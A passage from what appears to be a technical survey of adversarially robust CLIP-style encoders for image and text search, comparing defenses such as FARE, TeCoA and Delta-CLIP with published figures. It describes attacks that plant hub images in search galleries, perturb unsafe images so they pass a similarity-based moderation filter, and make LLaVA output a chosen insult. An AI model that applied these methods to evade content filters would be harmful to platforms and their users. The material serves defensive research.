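| QT-AFT | 46.1 | 28.1 | 34.3 | 20.2 |
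| TRAG | 49.2 | 31.0 | 35.8 | 21.6 |

TeCoA has the lowest recall of the fine-tuned encoders in every column, so training on captions isn't enough to preserve retrieval. FARE has higher recall even though it trains without captions. Keeping the embeddings close to the originals evidently matters more than the kind of text in the loss.

Captions help when the loss also keeps the embeddings close to their original values. QT-AFT adds only the caption loss to FARE, and this raises R@1 by 1.1 and 3.0 points on clean images and by 2.5 and 2.7 points under attack. Cui and colleagues repeated the experiment with CoCa and SigLIP, two later models that also embed images and texts in a shared space. The gains on COCO were 1.0 to 3.8 points on clean images and 1.7 to 4.4 points under attack.

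The combination doesn't always work. AdvFLYP beats FARE under attack on CLIP but falls behind it on CoCa, where its attacked R@1 on COCO was 33.5% for image-to-text search and 24.2% for text-to-image search, compared with 34.5% and 25.8% for FARE. Classification accuracy can also be a misleading guide to retrieval robustness. On CLIP, AdvFLYP's robust accuracy on 16 classification datasets was 29.0%, below FARE's 30.1%, although its attacked recall was higher in both search directions.

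The change in recall on clean images depends on the direction of the search. With TRAG, image-to-text R@1 falls 4.0 points below the original CLIP, while text-to-image R@1 rises 2.5 points above it. On Flickr30K, image-to-text falls by 1.5 points and text-to-image rises by 3.7. The gain probably comes from extra training on captions rather than from robustness. CoCa and SigLIP were already better at text-to-image search, and every method lowered their recall on COCO in both directions. The comparison does not include CLIP fine-tuned on CC3M without attacks, which would be a fairer baseline.

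These attacks break the original encoder almost completely, but a robust encoder should be tested against stronger ones. For classification, Cui and colleagues used two of AutoAttack's components, whereas the retrieval figures come from ordinary PGD and might fall under a stronger attack. The text-to-image figures also presumably come from a gallery in which every image is perturbed, so a photograph of some other sleeping dog matches the caption less well too. If only the correct image were perturbed, it could rank lower.

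### What a detailed caption adds

Web captions are often short or vague, so *Quality Text, Robust Vision* used a vision-language model, InternVL-2.5-8B, to describe each ImageNet photograph in about 50 words, close to the limit of CLIP's text encoder. The researchers then trained a ViT-B/16 for two epochs, using ten PGD steps at a radius of 4/255. They tested it on 1,000 images from each of 16 other classification datasets, using AutoAttack at the same radius. They did not test retrieval in this experiment, but they varied the training text in ways that are relevant to it.

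| Text used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (FARE) | 50.3 | 22.4 |
| Class names | 49.7 | 23.3 |
| Full captions | 51.6 | 25.8 |
| Captions from a smaller model | 50.9 | 24.7 |
| Nouns only | 51.1 | 25.6 |
| No adjectives or adverbs | 51.1 | 24.3 |
| No nouns | 49.9 | 23.2 |
| Words in random order | 49.9 | 24.0 |

Adversarial training on captions scores 2.5 points higher under attack than adversarial training on class names. Most of that gain remains when the captions are reduced to their nouns, perhaps because a caption often names several things in the picture instead of just one. Sampling error on this many images is about 0.3 points, so the smallest differences are weak evidence, and results can also vary between training runs.

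The choice of caption words matters more on some tasks. DTD is a dataset of textures with labels such as "striped". Removing all nouns from the training captions raised robust accuracy on DTD from 14.6% to 20.8%, although it lowered the average. This suggests that training captions should resemble the queries a site expects. For example, a furniture shop whose customers search by color and material would want captions that mention both.

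The advantage is less certain for larger encoders. On a ViT-L/14, QT-AFT had higher clean accuracy than FARE over 12 datasets (57.2% against 54.5%) but lower robust accuracy (24.7% against 25.5%). PCAM, a dataset of tissue scans, distorts this comparison because FARE again scored 48.0% on it both with and without an attack. Without PCAM, QT-AFT has the higher robust accuracy, at 24.3% against 23.5%.

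### When several captions fit one image

For each image, the caption loss treats one caption as right and all others in the batch as wrong, but many captions also fit images they weren't written for. *Revising Image-Text Retrieval via Multi-Modal Entailment* (2022) describes such matches as frequent in retrieval datasets and reports that accounting for them improved retrieval in experiments with ordinary training.

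In adversarial training, the problem affects the attack as well as the loss. Suppose a batch contains two captions that both describe an image, each with a similarity of 0.30, and no other caption comes close. At τ = 0.01, the loss is 0.69 even though the image embedding is correct. If PGD changes the similarities to 0.28 for the image's own caption and 0.32 for the other, the loss rises to 4.0, as it might in a successful attack. But a search with this image still returns a correct description first. PGD has used its perturbation budget on a harmless change, and the weight update then trains the encoder to resist that change.

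Conversely, an image pushed away from one caption may still match its other captions, as with Co-Attack. Training on such images would not prepare the encoder for SGA, which attacks several captions at once.

One remedy is to use all the captions that fit. Let P_i be the set of correct captions for image i. Each of them then competes only with the incorrect ones:

$$L_{\text{many}}(z_i) = -\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{p\in P_i}\log\frac{e^{s(z_i,t_p)/\tau}}{e^{s(z_i,t_p)/\tau}+\sum_{n\notin P_i} e^{s(z_i,t_n)/\tau}}$$

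In the example, this loss stays near zero when PGD shifts the image from one correct caption to the other. PGD can raise the loss only by moving the image closer to captions that don't fit. COCO and Flickr30K could supply the data, since they have about five captions per image. CC3M has only one, so the comparison on CC3M can't show how much this loss would help.

FARE's loss avoids the problem because its target is the image's original embedding, which already lies near every caption that CLIP scores as a good match. This may partly explain why QT-AFT retrieves better than a model trained with TeCoA's loss on the same captions.

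### Adversarial training from the beginning

Fine-tuning has to undo an encoder's learned reliance on fragile details. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead trained a CLIP model on attacked images from the start. They argue that fine-tuning on ImageNet overfits the model to a small, uniform set of photographs.

Wang and colleagues' model, Delta-CLIP, has a ViT-H/14 image encoder and was trained on DataComp-1B, which contains more than a billion image-text pairs from the web. Half of the captions are the original web texts, and a model generated the other half. The researchers first trained the text encoder on clean data and then froze it. PGD perturbs the images to raise CLIP's contrastive loss in both directions, so that images match the wrong captions and captions match the wrong images. They also added a caption-generation loss because it improved both clean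 and robust results in early trials.

Attacking billions of images is expensive, so most of the training used small ones:

| Stage | Image size (pixels) | PGD steps | Radius | Training images seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

If the compute for each image is proportional to its number of patches, this amounts to about 7.3 billion passes at the normal image size, roughly 260 times as many as FARE needs, and the encoder is larger. Training took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

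Wang and colleagues measured clean recall for Delta-CLIP and for the published TeCoA and FARE encoders trained on ImageNet. The values appear to be R@1 percentages.

| Encoder | COCO, text-to-image | COCO, image-to-text | Flickr30K, text-to-image | Flickr30K, image-to-text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 36.5 | 56.4 | 65.3 | 85.1 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 32.9 | 40.3 | 60.3 | 69.8 |
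| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 38.6 | 53.6 | 68.5 | 84.1 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 27.8 | 32.9 | 53.0 | 58.5 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 34.2 | 45.9 | 54.0 | 77.6 |
| Delta-CLIP, ViT-H/14 | 49.2 | 68.4 | 75.5 | 90.7 |

These results settle how much more TeCoA costs than FARE in clean retrieval. At 2/255, TeCoA loses 16.1 points in image-to-text search on COCO and FARE loses 2.8. At 4/255, the losses are 23.5 and 10.5. As on CC3M, text-to-image search suffers less, and FARE trained at 2/255 even improves it by 2.1 points. (The original ViT-L/14 scores 36.5% here but 49.1% in Abad Rocamora and colleagues' test, which strengthens the suspicion that they searched a smaller gallery.)

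Delta-CLIP has the highest recall in every column, but it also has a larger encoder, larger images, more varied data and better captions than the others, so adversarial training may still have reduced its recall. Measuring that effect would require training the same model on the same data without attacks. A site that only wants a good robust encoder may not need that comparison, since Delta-CLIP beats the original ViT-L/14 by 12.7 points in text-to-image search on COCO.

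Wang and colleagues attacked only classification and chatbots, so it is unknown how much of this recall survives an attack. On ImageNet classification, two of AutoAttack's PGD variants at 4/255, with 100 steps each, left Delta-CLIP with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 42.5% for TeCoA and 35.4% for FARE, both trained at that radius. On Stanford Cars, Delta-CLIP kept 88.0% and FARE 12.7%. On EuroSAT's satellite images, however, Delta-CLIP kept only 5.0%, less than either TeCoA or FARE, so training on more than a billion web images evidently doesn't protect an encoder on pictures that are rare on the web.

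Captioning is a closer comparison to search. On COCO images attacked at 4/255, LLaVA had a CIDEr captioning score of 100.1 with Delta-CLIP as its image encoder and 52.8 with FARE. At 8/255 the scores were 76.4 and 30.4. Part of Delta-CLIP's lead may come from LLaVA's training, since Wang and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA to use Delta-CLIP.

Their targeted attacks suggest that robust encoders may still be vulnerable to hubs. They repeated Schlarmann and colleagues' test with LLaVA, using six target sentences, ten COCO images for each and 5,000 attack steps. At 4/255, every attack on TeCoA and FARE again failed. At 16/255, the radius of the main hub attack, 65.0% succeeded against FARE and 26.7% against TeCoA, both trained at 4/255. Delta-CLIP's encoder was also vulnerable. At 16/255, attacks targeting one of the sentences, an insult, succeeded on nine of ten images. Only further adversarial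 training of the whole chatbot reduced the average success rate to 3.3%, and this defense isn't available to a search system because it has no language model to train.

Robust encoders trained at 4/255 will probably not stop a hub at 16/255, since a hub is an easier target than an exact sentence. The radius makes a large difference, though. At 8/255, where hubs still work well on an undefended encoder, the targeted attacks succeeded in only 1.7% of cases against each of FARE and Delta-CLIP.

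### Training on the collection that people will search

A site with its own captioned images can use them for adversarial training. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models through Low-Rank Adaptation*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained BLIP, another vision-language model, on the training images and captions of COCO and Flickr30K. Their method, AdvLoRA, changes only a small part of the network.

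It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W_0 and learns a correction as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \alpha AB$$

For a 768 by 768 matrix and a rank of 10, A and B together have 15,360 parameters, compared with 589,824 in the full matrix. Ordinary LoRA starts with AB at zero. AdvLoRA instead groups the columns of W_0 into ten clusters, uses the cluster centers to set B and the distances to them to set A, and then brings the product AB closer to W_0. It also learns the factor α. AdvLoRA trains 2.8 million parameters, compared with 223 million in full fine-tuning, but still needs 94% of full fine-tuning's training time and 85% of its memory.

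Ji and colleagues trained and tested with three PGD steps at 1/255. The table shows their mean recall under this attack, averaged over R@1, R@5 and R@10 in both search directions.

| Method | COCO, ordinary training | COCO, adversarial training | Flickr30K, ordinary training | Flickr30K, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 66.2 | 73.7 | 36.9 | 76.0 |
| LoRA | 58.4 | 57.7 | 75.3 | 76.8 |
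| AdvLoRA | 60.3 | 76.1 | 75.5 | 78.8 |

On COCO, AdvLoRA gains almost 16 points from adversarial training while ordinary LoRA gains nothing, so the initialization of the low-rank update seems to matter. The attack on Flickr30K is too weak to show much about a defense, because an ordinary LoRA model that never saw an attacked image still scores 75.3%, only 3.5 points below AdvLoRA.

More steps don't make the attack much stronger. With 20 steps, AdvLoRA's mean recall on COCO fell only from 76.1% to 75.4%, so the small radius or the choice of loss may be limiting the attack. Single-step and query-based attacks did less damage than PGD, as expected if the gradient is reliable. But the query-based Square Attack had only 500 queries per image, a tenth of what AutoAttack allows, and all of these tests used a model that had trained on the same kind of attack.

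It is unclear how much AdvLoRA reduces recall on clean images. Ji and colleagues report a mean clean recall of 79.9% but give no figure for BLIP without adversarial training, and they name the dataset as COCO in one place and Flickr30K in another. They also report a clean recall of 71.7% for adversarial full fine-tuning, which is lower than its recall under attack on either dataset. Attacking images should not improve retrieval, so the clean results probably contain an error or come from different models.

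Even reliable figures would need a careful choice of baseline, because training on the test domain raises clean performance and hides the loss from adversarial training. Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024) measured this for classification in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the original CLIP had a clean accuracy of 62.3%. Adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 with TeCoA raised this to 80.0%, but ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 85.2%, so the adversarial training lost about five points relative to ordinary training. Fine-tuning with TeCoA on ImageNet instead lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 49.8%, about 12 points below the original CLIP.

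The same encoder design and loss can appear to gain 18 points or lose 12, depending on the training data. A shop that adversarially trains an encoder on its own product photographs should compare it with one fine-tuned in the ordinary way on the same photographs. It should also test with real queries, which may differ a lot from the captions its staff wrote.

### When the attacker changes the text as well

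The methods above attack only the images during training. Zhou and colleagues also attack the text, and they train both encoders. In MMCoA (multimodal contrastive adversarial training), one half of the loss compares an attacked image z with clean text t, and the other half compares the clean image x with attacked text t′:

$$L_{\text{MMCoA}} = \tfrac{1}{2}L(z,t)+\tfrac{1}{2}L(x,t')$$

Each L is a contrastive loss like the one for captions above. PGD perturbs the images, with ten steps at 1/255. For the text, BERT-Attack looks for the word whose replacement would move the text embedding furthest, and takes the replacement from a short list of words that a language model predicts as likely in that position. Zhou and colleagues paired each attacked input with a clean input to the other encoder because matching attacked images to attacked texts would give the training no reliable target.

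For the retrieval test, Zhou and colleagues trained MMCoA with a ViT-B/32 image encoder on ImageNet, using texts of the form "This is a photo of a" followed by the class name rather than captions. Most text attacks during training therefore replaced the class name. They then ran Co-Attack on COCO at 2/255 with ten steps, changing both images and captions. All figures are recall in percent under that attack.

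| Model | Image-to-text, R@1 | Image-to-text, R@10 | Text-to-image, R@1 | Text-to-image, R@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 3.94 | 15.42 | 1.73 | 7.99 |
| TeCoA | 10.94 | 35.76 | 7.40 | 26.33 |
| MMCoA | 13.22 | 39.12 | 7.39 | 26.55 |

Under attack, MMCoA improves image-to-text R@1 by 2.28 points over TeCoA, or 114 of COCO's 5,000 test images. The two are tied in text-to-image search. The table doesn't report clean recall, so it can't show which method lost more recall on clean images. In classification, their average clean accuracy over 15 datasets was nearly equal, at 54.6% and 54.3%, compared with 63.1% for the original CLIP.

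MMCoA trains the text encoder against attacks, so a tie in text-to-image search is disappointing. Its narrow training text may explain the result. When only the text was attacked in ImageNet classification, MMCoA's accuracy was 41.3% and TeCoA's was 15.8%. But Zhou and colleagues found that no method improved robustness to attacked text by much on datasets with other class names. MMCoA seems to have learned to handle substitutes for ImageNet's 1,000 class names, which helps little when a word is changed in a caption like "a man rides a wave on a surfboard". The evidence that LEAF helps search is better. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested it against misspelled queries, although changing characters is a different attack from replacing words.

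#### Co-Attack is a weak test of robust encoders

The original CLIP scored 3.94% in image-to-text search on COCO under ten-step Co-Attack. In Cui and colleagues' test on a ViT-B/16, it scored 0.10% under PGD at the same radius, with the captions unchanged. The encoders differ, but Co-Attack can also change the text, so it should do more damage than PGD.

Cui and colleagues' experiments with attacked text on Flickr30K support the same conclusion. They tested the encoders they had fine-tuned on CC3M against three attacks. BERT-Attack changes only the text, Sep-Attack perturbs image and text independently, and Co-Attack coordinates the two changes. Each figure is the average of R@1 and R@10 for image-to-text search.

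| Encoder | BERT-Attack | Sep-Attack | Co-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 41.9 | 26.1 | 51.7 |
| FARE | 53.2 | 33.5 | 55.4 |
| AdvFLYP | 48.2 | 31.5 | 58.1 |
| QT-AFT | 51.5 | 33.8 | 58.9 |
| TRAG | 54.2 | 35.4 | 61.8 |

Recall is higher under Co-Attack than under the text-only attack for every encoder, in both image-to-text and text-to-image search. A joint attack can leave the image unchanged, so a well-optimized one should do at least as much damage as the text-only attack. Sep-Attack, which perturbs image and text independently, does far more damage than Co-Attack. In the original Co-Attack experiments on undefended CLIP, the coordinated attack did more damage than the independent one. Coordination apparently stops helping once the image encoder is robust, and MMCoA's small lead on COCO needs confirmation under a stronger attack.

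The text-only results also show that a robust image encoder leaves retrieval vulnerable to attacks on the text. Changing the text alone reduced FARE's average on Flickr30K from 87.8% on clean data to 53.2%. None of these encoders was trained against attacked text.

The value of a robust text encoder depends on who writes the text. An attacker who uploads an image to an online shop controls its pixels and perhaps its description, but not what other customers type. A robust text encoder can protect searches over stored captions and help users who misspell a word. It does not directly protect against a hub, because the hub attack does not change any queries. Retraining the text encoder moves the center of the query embeddings, but an attacker who has the new encoder can find that center again by encoding 100 captions.

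## Do robust encoders help when images are searched by image?

Image-to-image retrieval uses only CLIP's image encoder. The system ranks gallery images by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the query image's embedding. A shop can use this to find products that look like a customer's photograph, and a website can use it to filter uploads. The website keeps a pool of images labeled safe or unsafe and gives each upload the label of the most similar image in the pool. An attacker could try to get a forbidden image past this filter by perturbing it until its nearest neighbor is a safe image. In this attack, the attacker controls the query but not the gallery, which the website controls.

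Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested robust encoders on image-to-image search. They fine-tuned three OpenCLIP encoders, two Vision Transformers and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B, on ImageNet at a radius of 4/255. They fine-tuned each once with FARE, which keeps embeddings close to their original values, and once with TeCoA, which uses class names. They also applied FARE to DINO, an image encoder that can't use TeCoA because it has no text encoder.

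### Robust encoders agree better with people

The first tests measured how well an encoder's similarities match human judgment, not retrieval or classification. People look at a reference image and two others and choose the one more like the reference. The encoder's choice is the image with the higher cosine similarity to the reference. Random guessing would match the human choice half the time. The tests use two datasets, NIGHTS and BAPPS. NIGHTS contains synthetic images that differ in pose, perspective, color, shape or number of objects. BAPPS contains small image patches with distortions such as blur, and about 484,000 human judgments, according to *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026).

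The attacks perturb the reference image at 4/255, using 100 steps of AutoAttack's version of PGD. The table gives the percentage of choices that match the human ones.

| Encoder | NIGHTS, clean | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, clean | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, original CLIP | 85.1 | 0.0 | 69.1 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B/32, FARE | 91.1 | 71.8 | 74.1 | 20.3 |
| ViT-B/32, TeCoA | 91.0 | 79.1 | 74.1 | 29.2 |
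| ConvNeXt-B, original CLIP | 87.2 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 0.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B, FARE | 90.6 | 74.3 | 74.0 | 19.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B, TeCoA | 92.3 | 81.9 | 74.1 | 26.8 |

Adversarial fine-tuning improved clean accuracy on both datasets for every encoder, including DINO, whose accuracy rose from 90.2% to 90.9% on NIGHTS. But as usual, it lowered accuracy in zero-shot classification. With FARE, the ViT-B/32 gained 6.0 points on NIGHTS but lost 16.6 points of clean accuracy on average over 13 classification datasets.

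On NIGHTS, the robust accuracy of the ConvNeXt-B with FARE stayed at 74.3% when the attack ran for 1,000 steps, and 5,000 queries of Square Attack found no additional failures. Robustness on BAPPS is poor by comparison, since even the best result in the table is below the 50% expected from guessing.

Croce and colleagues suspect that adversarial training suppresses visual features that tiny pixel changes can alter, and that the remaining features are closer to those people use. Other research has found that robust classifiers depend more on shape and less on texture, as people do. In an experiment that fits this explanation, the researchers started from a gray image and changed its pixels until its embedding matched that of a COCO photograph. The images made with the original CLIP looked like noise, even though their embeddings had an average similarity of 0.99 to those of the photographs.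 The images made with FARE had recognizable subjects and colors, and sometimes legible text. When similarity to the photographs was measured with DINO, which was not used to make the images, it averaged 0.07 for the CLIP images and 0.43 for the FARE images.

The clean advantage mostly disappears when the encoders also train on NIGHTS. After ordinary fine-tuning on its human judgments, the ViT-B/32 scored 94.8% without adversarial training and 95.3% with FARE, so the original embeddings probably already contained the necessary information but gave other features too much weight. The difference in robustness remained after this extra training, with the ConvNeXt-B scoring 0.0% under attack for the original and 85.6% for FARE.

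### Getting an unsafe image past the filter

For the filtering test, Croce and colleagues built a pool of 500 neutral, 500 pornographic and 500 merely suggestive images. The suggestive images serve as a buffer, so a site could send uploads that match them to a human moderator. The attacker knows the encoder but not the pool, and collects 16 other safe images y_1 to y_16. With embeddings of length 1, the attack on an unsafe image x is

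$$\max_{|\delta|\le\epsilon}\;\frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} f(x+\delta)\cdot f(y_j)$$

The attack moves the image toward the average of 16 safe images, much as the hub attack moves an image toward the average of 100 captions. This attack ran for 200 steps with a radius of 8/255, twice the radius used in training.

The table compares the ConvNeXt-B encoders with three specialized similarity measures. DreamSim combines three image encoders trained on NIGHTS, LipSim uses a network designed for provable robustness, and R-LPIPS is an older measure trained adversarially on BAPPS. All figures are percentages of unsafe images. In each pair of columns, the remaining images matched the buffer.

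| Similarity measure | Caught, clean | Caught, attacked | Passed as safe, clean | Passed as safe, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 91.6 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 89.0 |
| FARE | 92.2 | 75.0 | 1.2 | 18.6 |
| TeCoA | 79.0 | 70.4 | 9.8 | 8.2 |
| DreamSim | 95.6 | 5.4 | 0.2 | 84.0 |
| LipSim | 65.8 | 26.2 | 21.6 | 50.2 |
| R-LPIPS | 62.6 | 35.2 | 10.2 | 41.2 |

FARE barely reduces performance on unattacked images and catches 75.0% of the attacked ones, whereas none of the three specialized measures catches more than 35.2%. How much TeCoA reduces performance on unattacked images depends heavily on the encoder. On a ViT-B/16, it caught only 32.2% of unattacked unsafe images, compared with 92.6% for the original encoder and 94.8% for FARE.

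FARE is less reliable at protecting harmless images. When the attack moved safe images toward unsafe ones, the share that the FARE encoder recognized as safe fell from 88.6% to 50.6%. An attacker could use this to flood moderators with false alarms.

A better attack would probably lower the 75.0%. With TeCoA, 9.8% of unsafe images passed as safe before the attack and 8.2% after it, so the attack made them slightly less likely to pass. The problem is the attack's loss, which pulls each upload toward the average of 16 safe images. An upload passes if its single nearest neighbor in the pool is safe, and the average is only a rough guide to where such a neighbor lies. An attacker who knew the pool could instead aim each upload at the safe image that is easiest to reach.

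How well a filter works can depend heavily on what the attacker knows about it. The makers of LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of web images and captions, removed about 176 million images with the help of a detector that adds a small classifier to a CLIP ViT-L/14. Croce and colleagues found that this detector caught 99.6% of unsafe images without an attack, 28.2% when the attacker knew only the CLIP encoder, and none when the attacker also had the classifier.

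They then rejected any image that either this detector or the FARE filter flagged as unsafe. The combination caught 91.0% of attacked images, even on the pessimistic assumption that an attacker who can fool each filter separately can fool both at once. That figure assumes that the attacker doesn't have the LAION classifier. If the attacker had it, the guaranteed rate would fall to the 82.8% that the FARE filter caught alone in this test without a buffer class. The combination also wrongly rejected 10.4% of harmless images, compared with 1.8% for the LAION detector alone.

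A second test measured how well the encoders filter out images of guns. The pool contained 500 Flickr photographs of firearms and 500 of animals and everyday objects, and the queries came from ImageNet's training set. The original ConvNeXt-B caught 99.1% of gun images, but only 9.9% after an attack at 8/255. FARE caught 98.0% without the attack and 92.4% with it, and also recognized slightly more of the harmless images. But FARE and TeCoA train on the same ImageNet set, so the robust encoders had probably been trained on attacked versions of the query photographs. The results for pornographic images are a better guide to performance on uploads that an encoder wasn't trained on.

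### Landmarks and street views

Making an encoder robust lowers its accuracy on unattacked images more when the search has to find one particular place. In the revised Oxford and Paris datasets, each of 70 queries shows a landmark, and the system has to find other photographs of it among about 5,000 images for Oxford and 6,300 for Paris. The measure is *mean average precision* (mAP), which rises as the correct images move up the ranking and reaches 100 when they all come first. Croce and colleagues attacked the queries at 4/255, pushing each embedding as far as possible from its original position. These are their results at medium difficulty.

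| Encoder | Oxford, clean | Oxford, attacked | Paris, clean | Paris, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, original CLIP | 44.7 | 0.9 | 74.6 | 2.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B, FARE | 42.2 | 33.4 | 64.1 | 58.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B, TeCoA | 34.1 | 32.1 | 58.8 | 57.4 |
| ViT-B/16, original CLIP | 47.2 | 1.0 | 74.3 | 2.8 |
| ViT-B/16, FARE | 37.0 | 29.2 | 59.7 | 55.9 |
| ViT-B/16, TeCoA | 31.6 | 27.9 | 53.1 | 49.8 |

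The researchers call the loss on clean images small, which fits the ConvNeXt-B with FARE on Oxford, but on Paris the same encoder lost 10.5 points and the ViT-B/16 lost 14.6. The robust encoders kept most of their precision under an attack that left the original encoders with almost none.

Cleaning the query can reduce accuracy less on such a task, at least when the attacker doesn't account for the cleaning. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) tested DINOv2, a successor to DINO, on Oxford's easy queries. An attack at 3/255 lowered its mAP from 84.5 to below 1. When they reduced each color channel to four levels and spread the rounding errors over neighboring pixels, mAP was 83.4 on clean images and between 71 and 82 under three attacks that didn't account for this step.

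The largest losses are in place recognition, in which a robot or car finds its position by searching a collection of street photographs with known locations. In *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026) tested two place recognition models built on DINOv2. Perturbing the query at 1/255 reduced R@1 to 0.2% or less on all four test sets.

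The ARAFT defense adds two terms to the models' ordinary training loss. The first is FARE's penalty on movement away from the original clean embedding. The second takes the photograph of the same place that is least similar to the attacked query and requires it to rank above the five most similar photographs of other places. If the term used the most similar correct photograph instead, the loss would vanish as soon as one match ranked safely above those five, and the models would learn little from most queries.

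The table shows R@1 for one of the models, SuperVLAD. The attack used 100 steps at 2/255.

| Test set | Original, clean | ARAFT, clean | ARAFT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitts30k | 92.3 | 90.7 | 76.4 |
| MSLS | 68.9 | 59.4 | 38.0 |
| SPED | 90.0 | 68.9 | 45.1 |
| Nordland | 85.7 | 68.7 | 24.7 |

The clean losses are 21.1 points on SPED and 17.0 on Nordland. Both datasets contain changes of season and light that differ strongly from the training images. When Kira and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the same data without attacks, it lost 6.5 points on Nordland, so most of the loss there comes from adversarial training. Without FARE's penalty, the losses were even larger, up to 41.0 points for the second model.

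### Why robustness can be free here and costly with text

When a system compares two images, both embeddings come from the same encoder, so changes that affect all images alike can cancel out. Suppose fine-tuning rotated every image embedding in the same way, and write the rotation as a matrix Q. Then

$$(Qf(x))\cdot(Qf(y)) = f(x)\cdot f(y)$$

and every image-to-image ranking would stay the same. The similarity to a caption would become (Qf(x))·g(t), which can be very different from f(x)·g(t), because the text encoder has not rotated with the images. Real fine-tuning does more than rotate, but TeCoA's results suggest that this freedom matters. TeCoA moves clean embeddings much further than FARE does and loses far more recall in caption search, yet it matches or beats FARE on both sets of human judgments.

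The lack of text can't be the whole explanation, since landmark search and place recognition don't use text either. These two tasks require fine detail. A NIGHTS question has only two possible answers, and shape, pose or color often decides between them. The filter needs only a broad category, and any of 500 pool images counts as a match. A search for one building has to distinguish it from thousands of others, many of them also old and made of stone, and adversarial training may weaken the details that separate them. A site that uses a FARE encoder to filter broad categories can therefore expect to lose little, while one that has to recognize individual buildings, products or works of art should expect a loss closer to the Paris figures.

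### Hubs among images

An attacker can also add a hub to a gallery that people search by image. Zhang and colleagues built such hubs at 16/255 by averaging 100 query images instead of captions. The gallery had one photograph of each of 200 bird species, and the other 5,724 photographs served as queries. The encoders had no defense. Figures are percentages of queries, and the right image is the one that shows the same species as the query.

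| Encoder | Right image first, clean gallery | Right image first, one hub added | Hub first | Hub among first ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, ViT | 59.5 | 56.6 | 4.1 | 90.7 |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 22.0 | 20.5 | 20.0 | 77.7 |
| ImageBind | 59.2 | 55.7 | 5.5 | 87.7 |
| AudioCLIP | 12.1 | 11.0 | 13.3 | 66.7 |

On the OpenCLIP ViT, a hub came first for 84.4% of queries in caption search but for only 4.1% here. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the gap between image and text embeddings, which helps a hub only when the queries are captions. Two random images in ImageBind have an average similarity of 0.292, so by the same geometry that limits text hubs, the most that any image can average across such a collection is about √0.292, or 0.54. Two photographs of the same species are probably more alike than that, so the right image usually stays ahead. (Bird photographs resemble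 one another more than random images do, which raises both numbers.)

The hub still reaches the first ten results for 90.7% of queries because it is closer to birds in general than most individual species are. Its median rank is about 5, behind the correct species and a few similar species. The small gallery makes the attack look more effective, since ten results are a twentieth of the gallery. If the gallery held 50 photographs of each species, the three or four species now ahead of the hub could push it below the first 150 results.

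Zhang and colleagues also attacked an image search application from a tutorial by Pinecone, which sells a database for embeddings. The application uses a proprietary version of CLIP, so they built the hubs on the public OpenCLIP ViT and uploaded them. With the same bird photographs, a hub ranked first for 7.5% of queries and in the top five for 31.7%. On the encoder used to build the hubs, a hub ranked first for only 4.1%. Pinecone's encoder is also worse at the task, ranking the right species first for only 25.4% of queries before the attack, and a hub overtakes weak matches more easily. The ResNet-50 and AudioCLIP fit the same pattern. A site could therefore make hubs less effective by choosing an encoder that is better at its type of search.

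These experiments did not include robust encoders. The closest evidence is the filtering test, where the attack also aims at an average of image embeddings. At 8/255, the attack gave 89.0% of unsafe images a safe nearest neighbor with the original CLIP and 18.6% with FARE. A robust encoder would probably weaken a hub in an image gallery similarly at that radius. But a hub aimed at captions can exploit the gap between images and text, and at 16/255 its perturbation can be twice as large.

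## Can a diffusion model clean an image before it is encoded?

A site can also keep the original CLIP encoder and clean each image before encoding it, which is called *purification*. This requires no retraining, and the text embeddings stay valid. The site can compute the embedding from the cleaned copy and still display the original, so visitors needn't notice any change. The cleaning step can be as simple as saving the image as a JPEG, or it can redraw the whole picture with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators.

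### Compression, blur and flips

JPEG compression splits an image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and describes each block as a mixture of patterns, from broad shading to fine checks. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, usually more coarsely for the fine ones. A perturbation that changes a pattern by much less than the rounding step often disappears. Blur removes fine patterns by averaging neighboring pixels. Random crops and flips move the perturbation away from the positions the attacker computed it for.

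All of these operations also alter image content that people search for. Blur can erase a distant bird, and a crop can cut off the second of two dogs. A flip turns "a cat to the left of a laptop" into a false description and mirrors any lettering.

In text-to-image search on COCO, Zhang and colleagues found that JPEG compression, blur, color changes, flips and geometric distortions lowered R@1 by an average of 14.1% across their four encoders. Their paper doesn't make clear whether this means percentage points or a relative fall, or whether they applied all the transformations at once. Without defense, the four encoders ranked the right image first for 36.0% of captions on average. That would drop to 21.9% if the 14.1% is in points and to about 31% if it is relative. Even the smaller loss, about five points, is slightly more than the largest loss Abad Rocamora and colleagues found for their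 robust encoders.

These transformations give limited protection, since the hubs described earlier that were optimized with them still ranked first for about a quarter of captions. The paper gives no figure for ordinary hubs after the transformations, so it doesn't show how much the transformations help against an attacker who doesn't know about them.

### Adding noise in order to remove it

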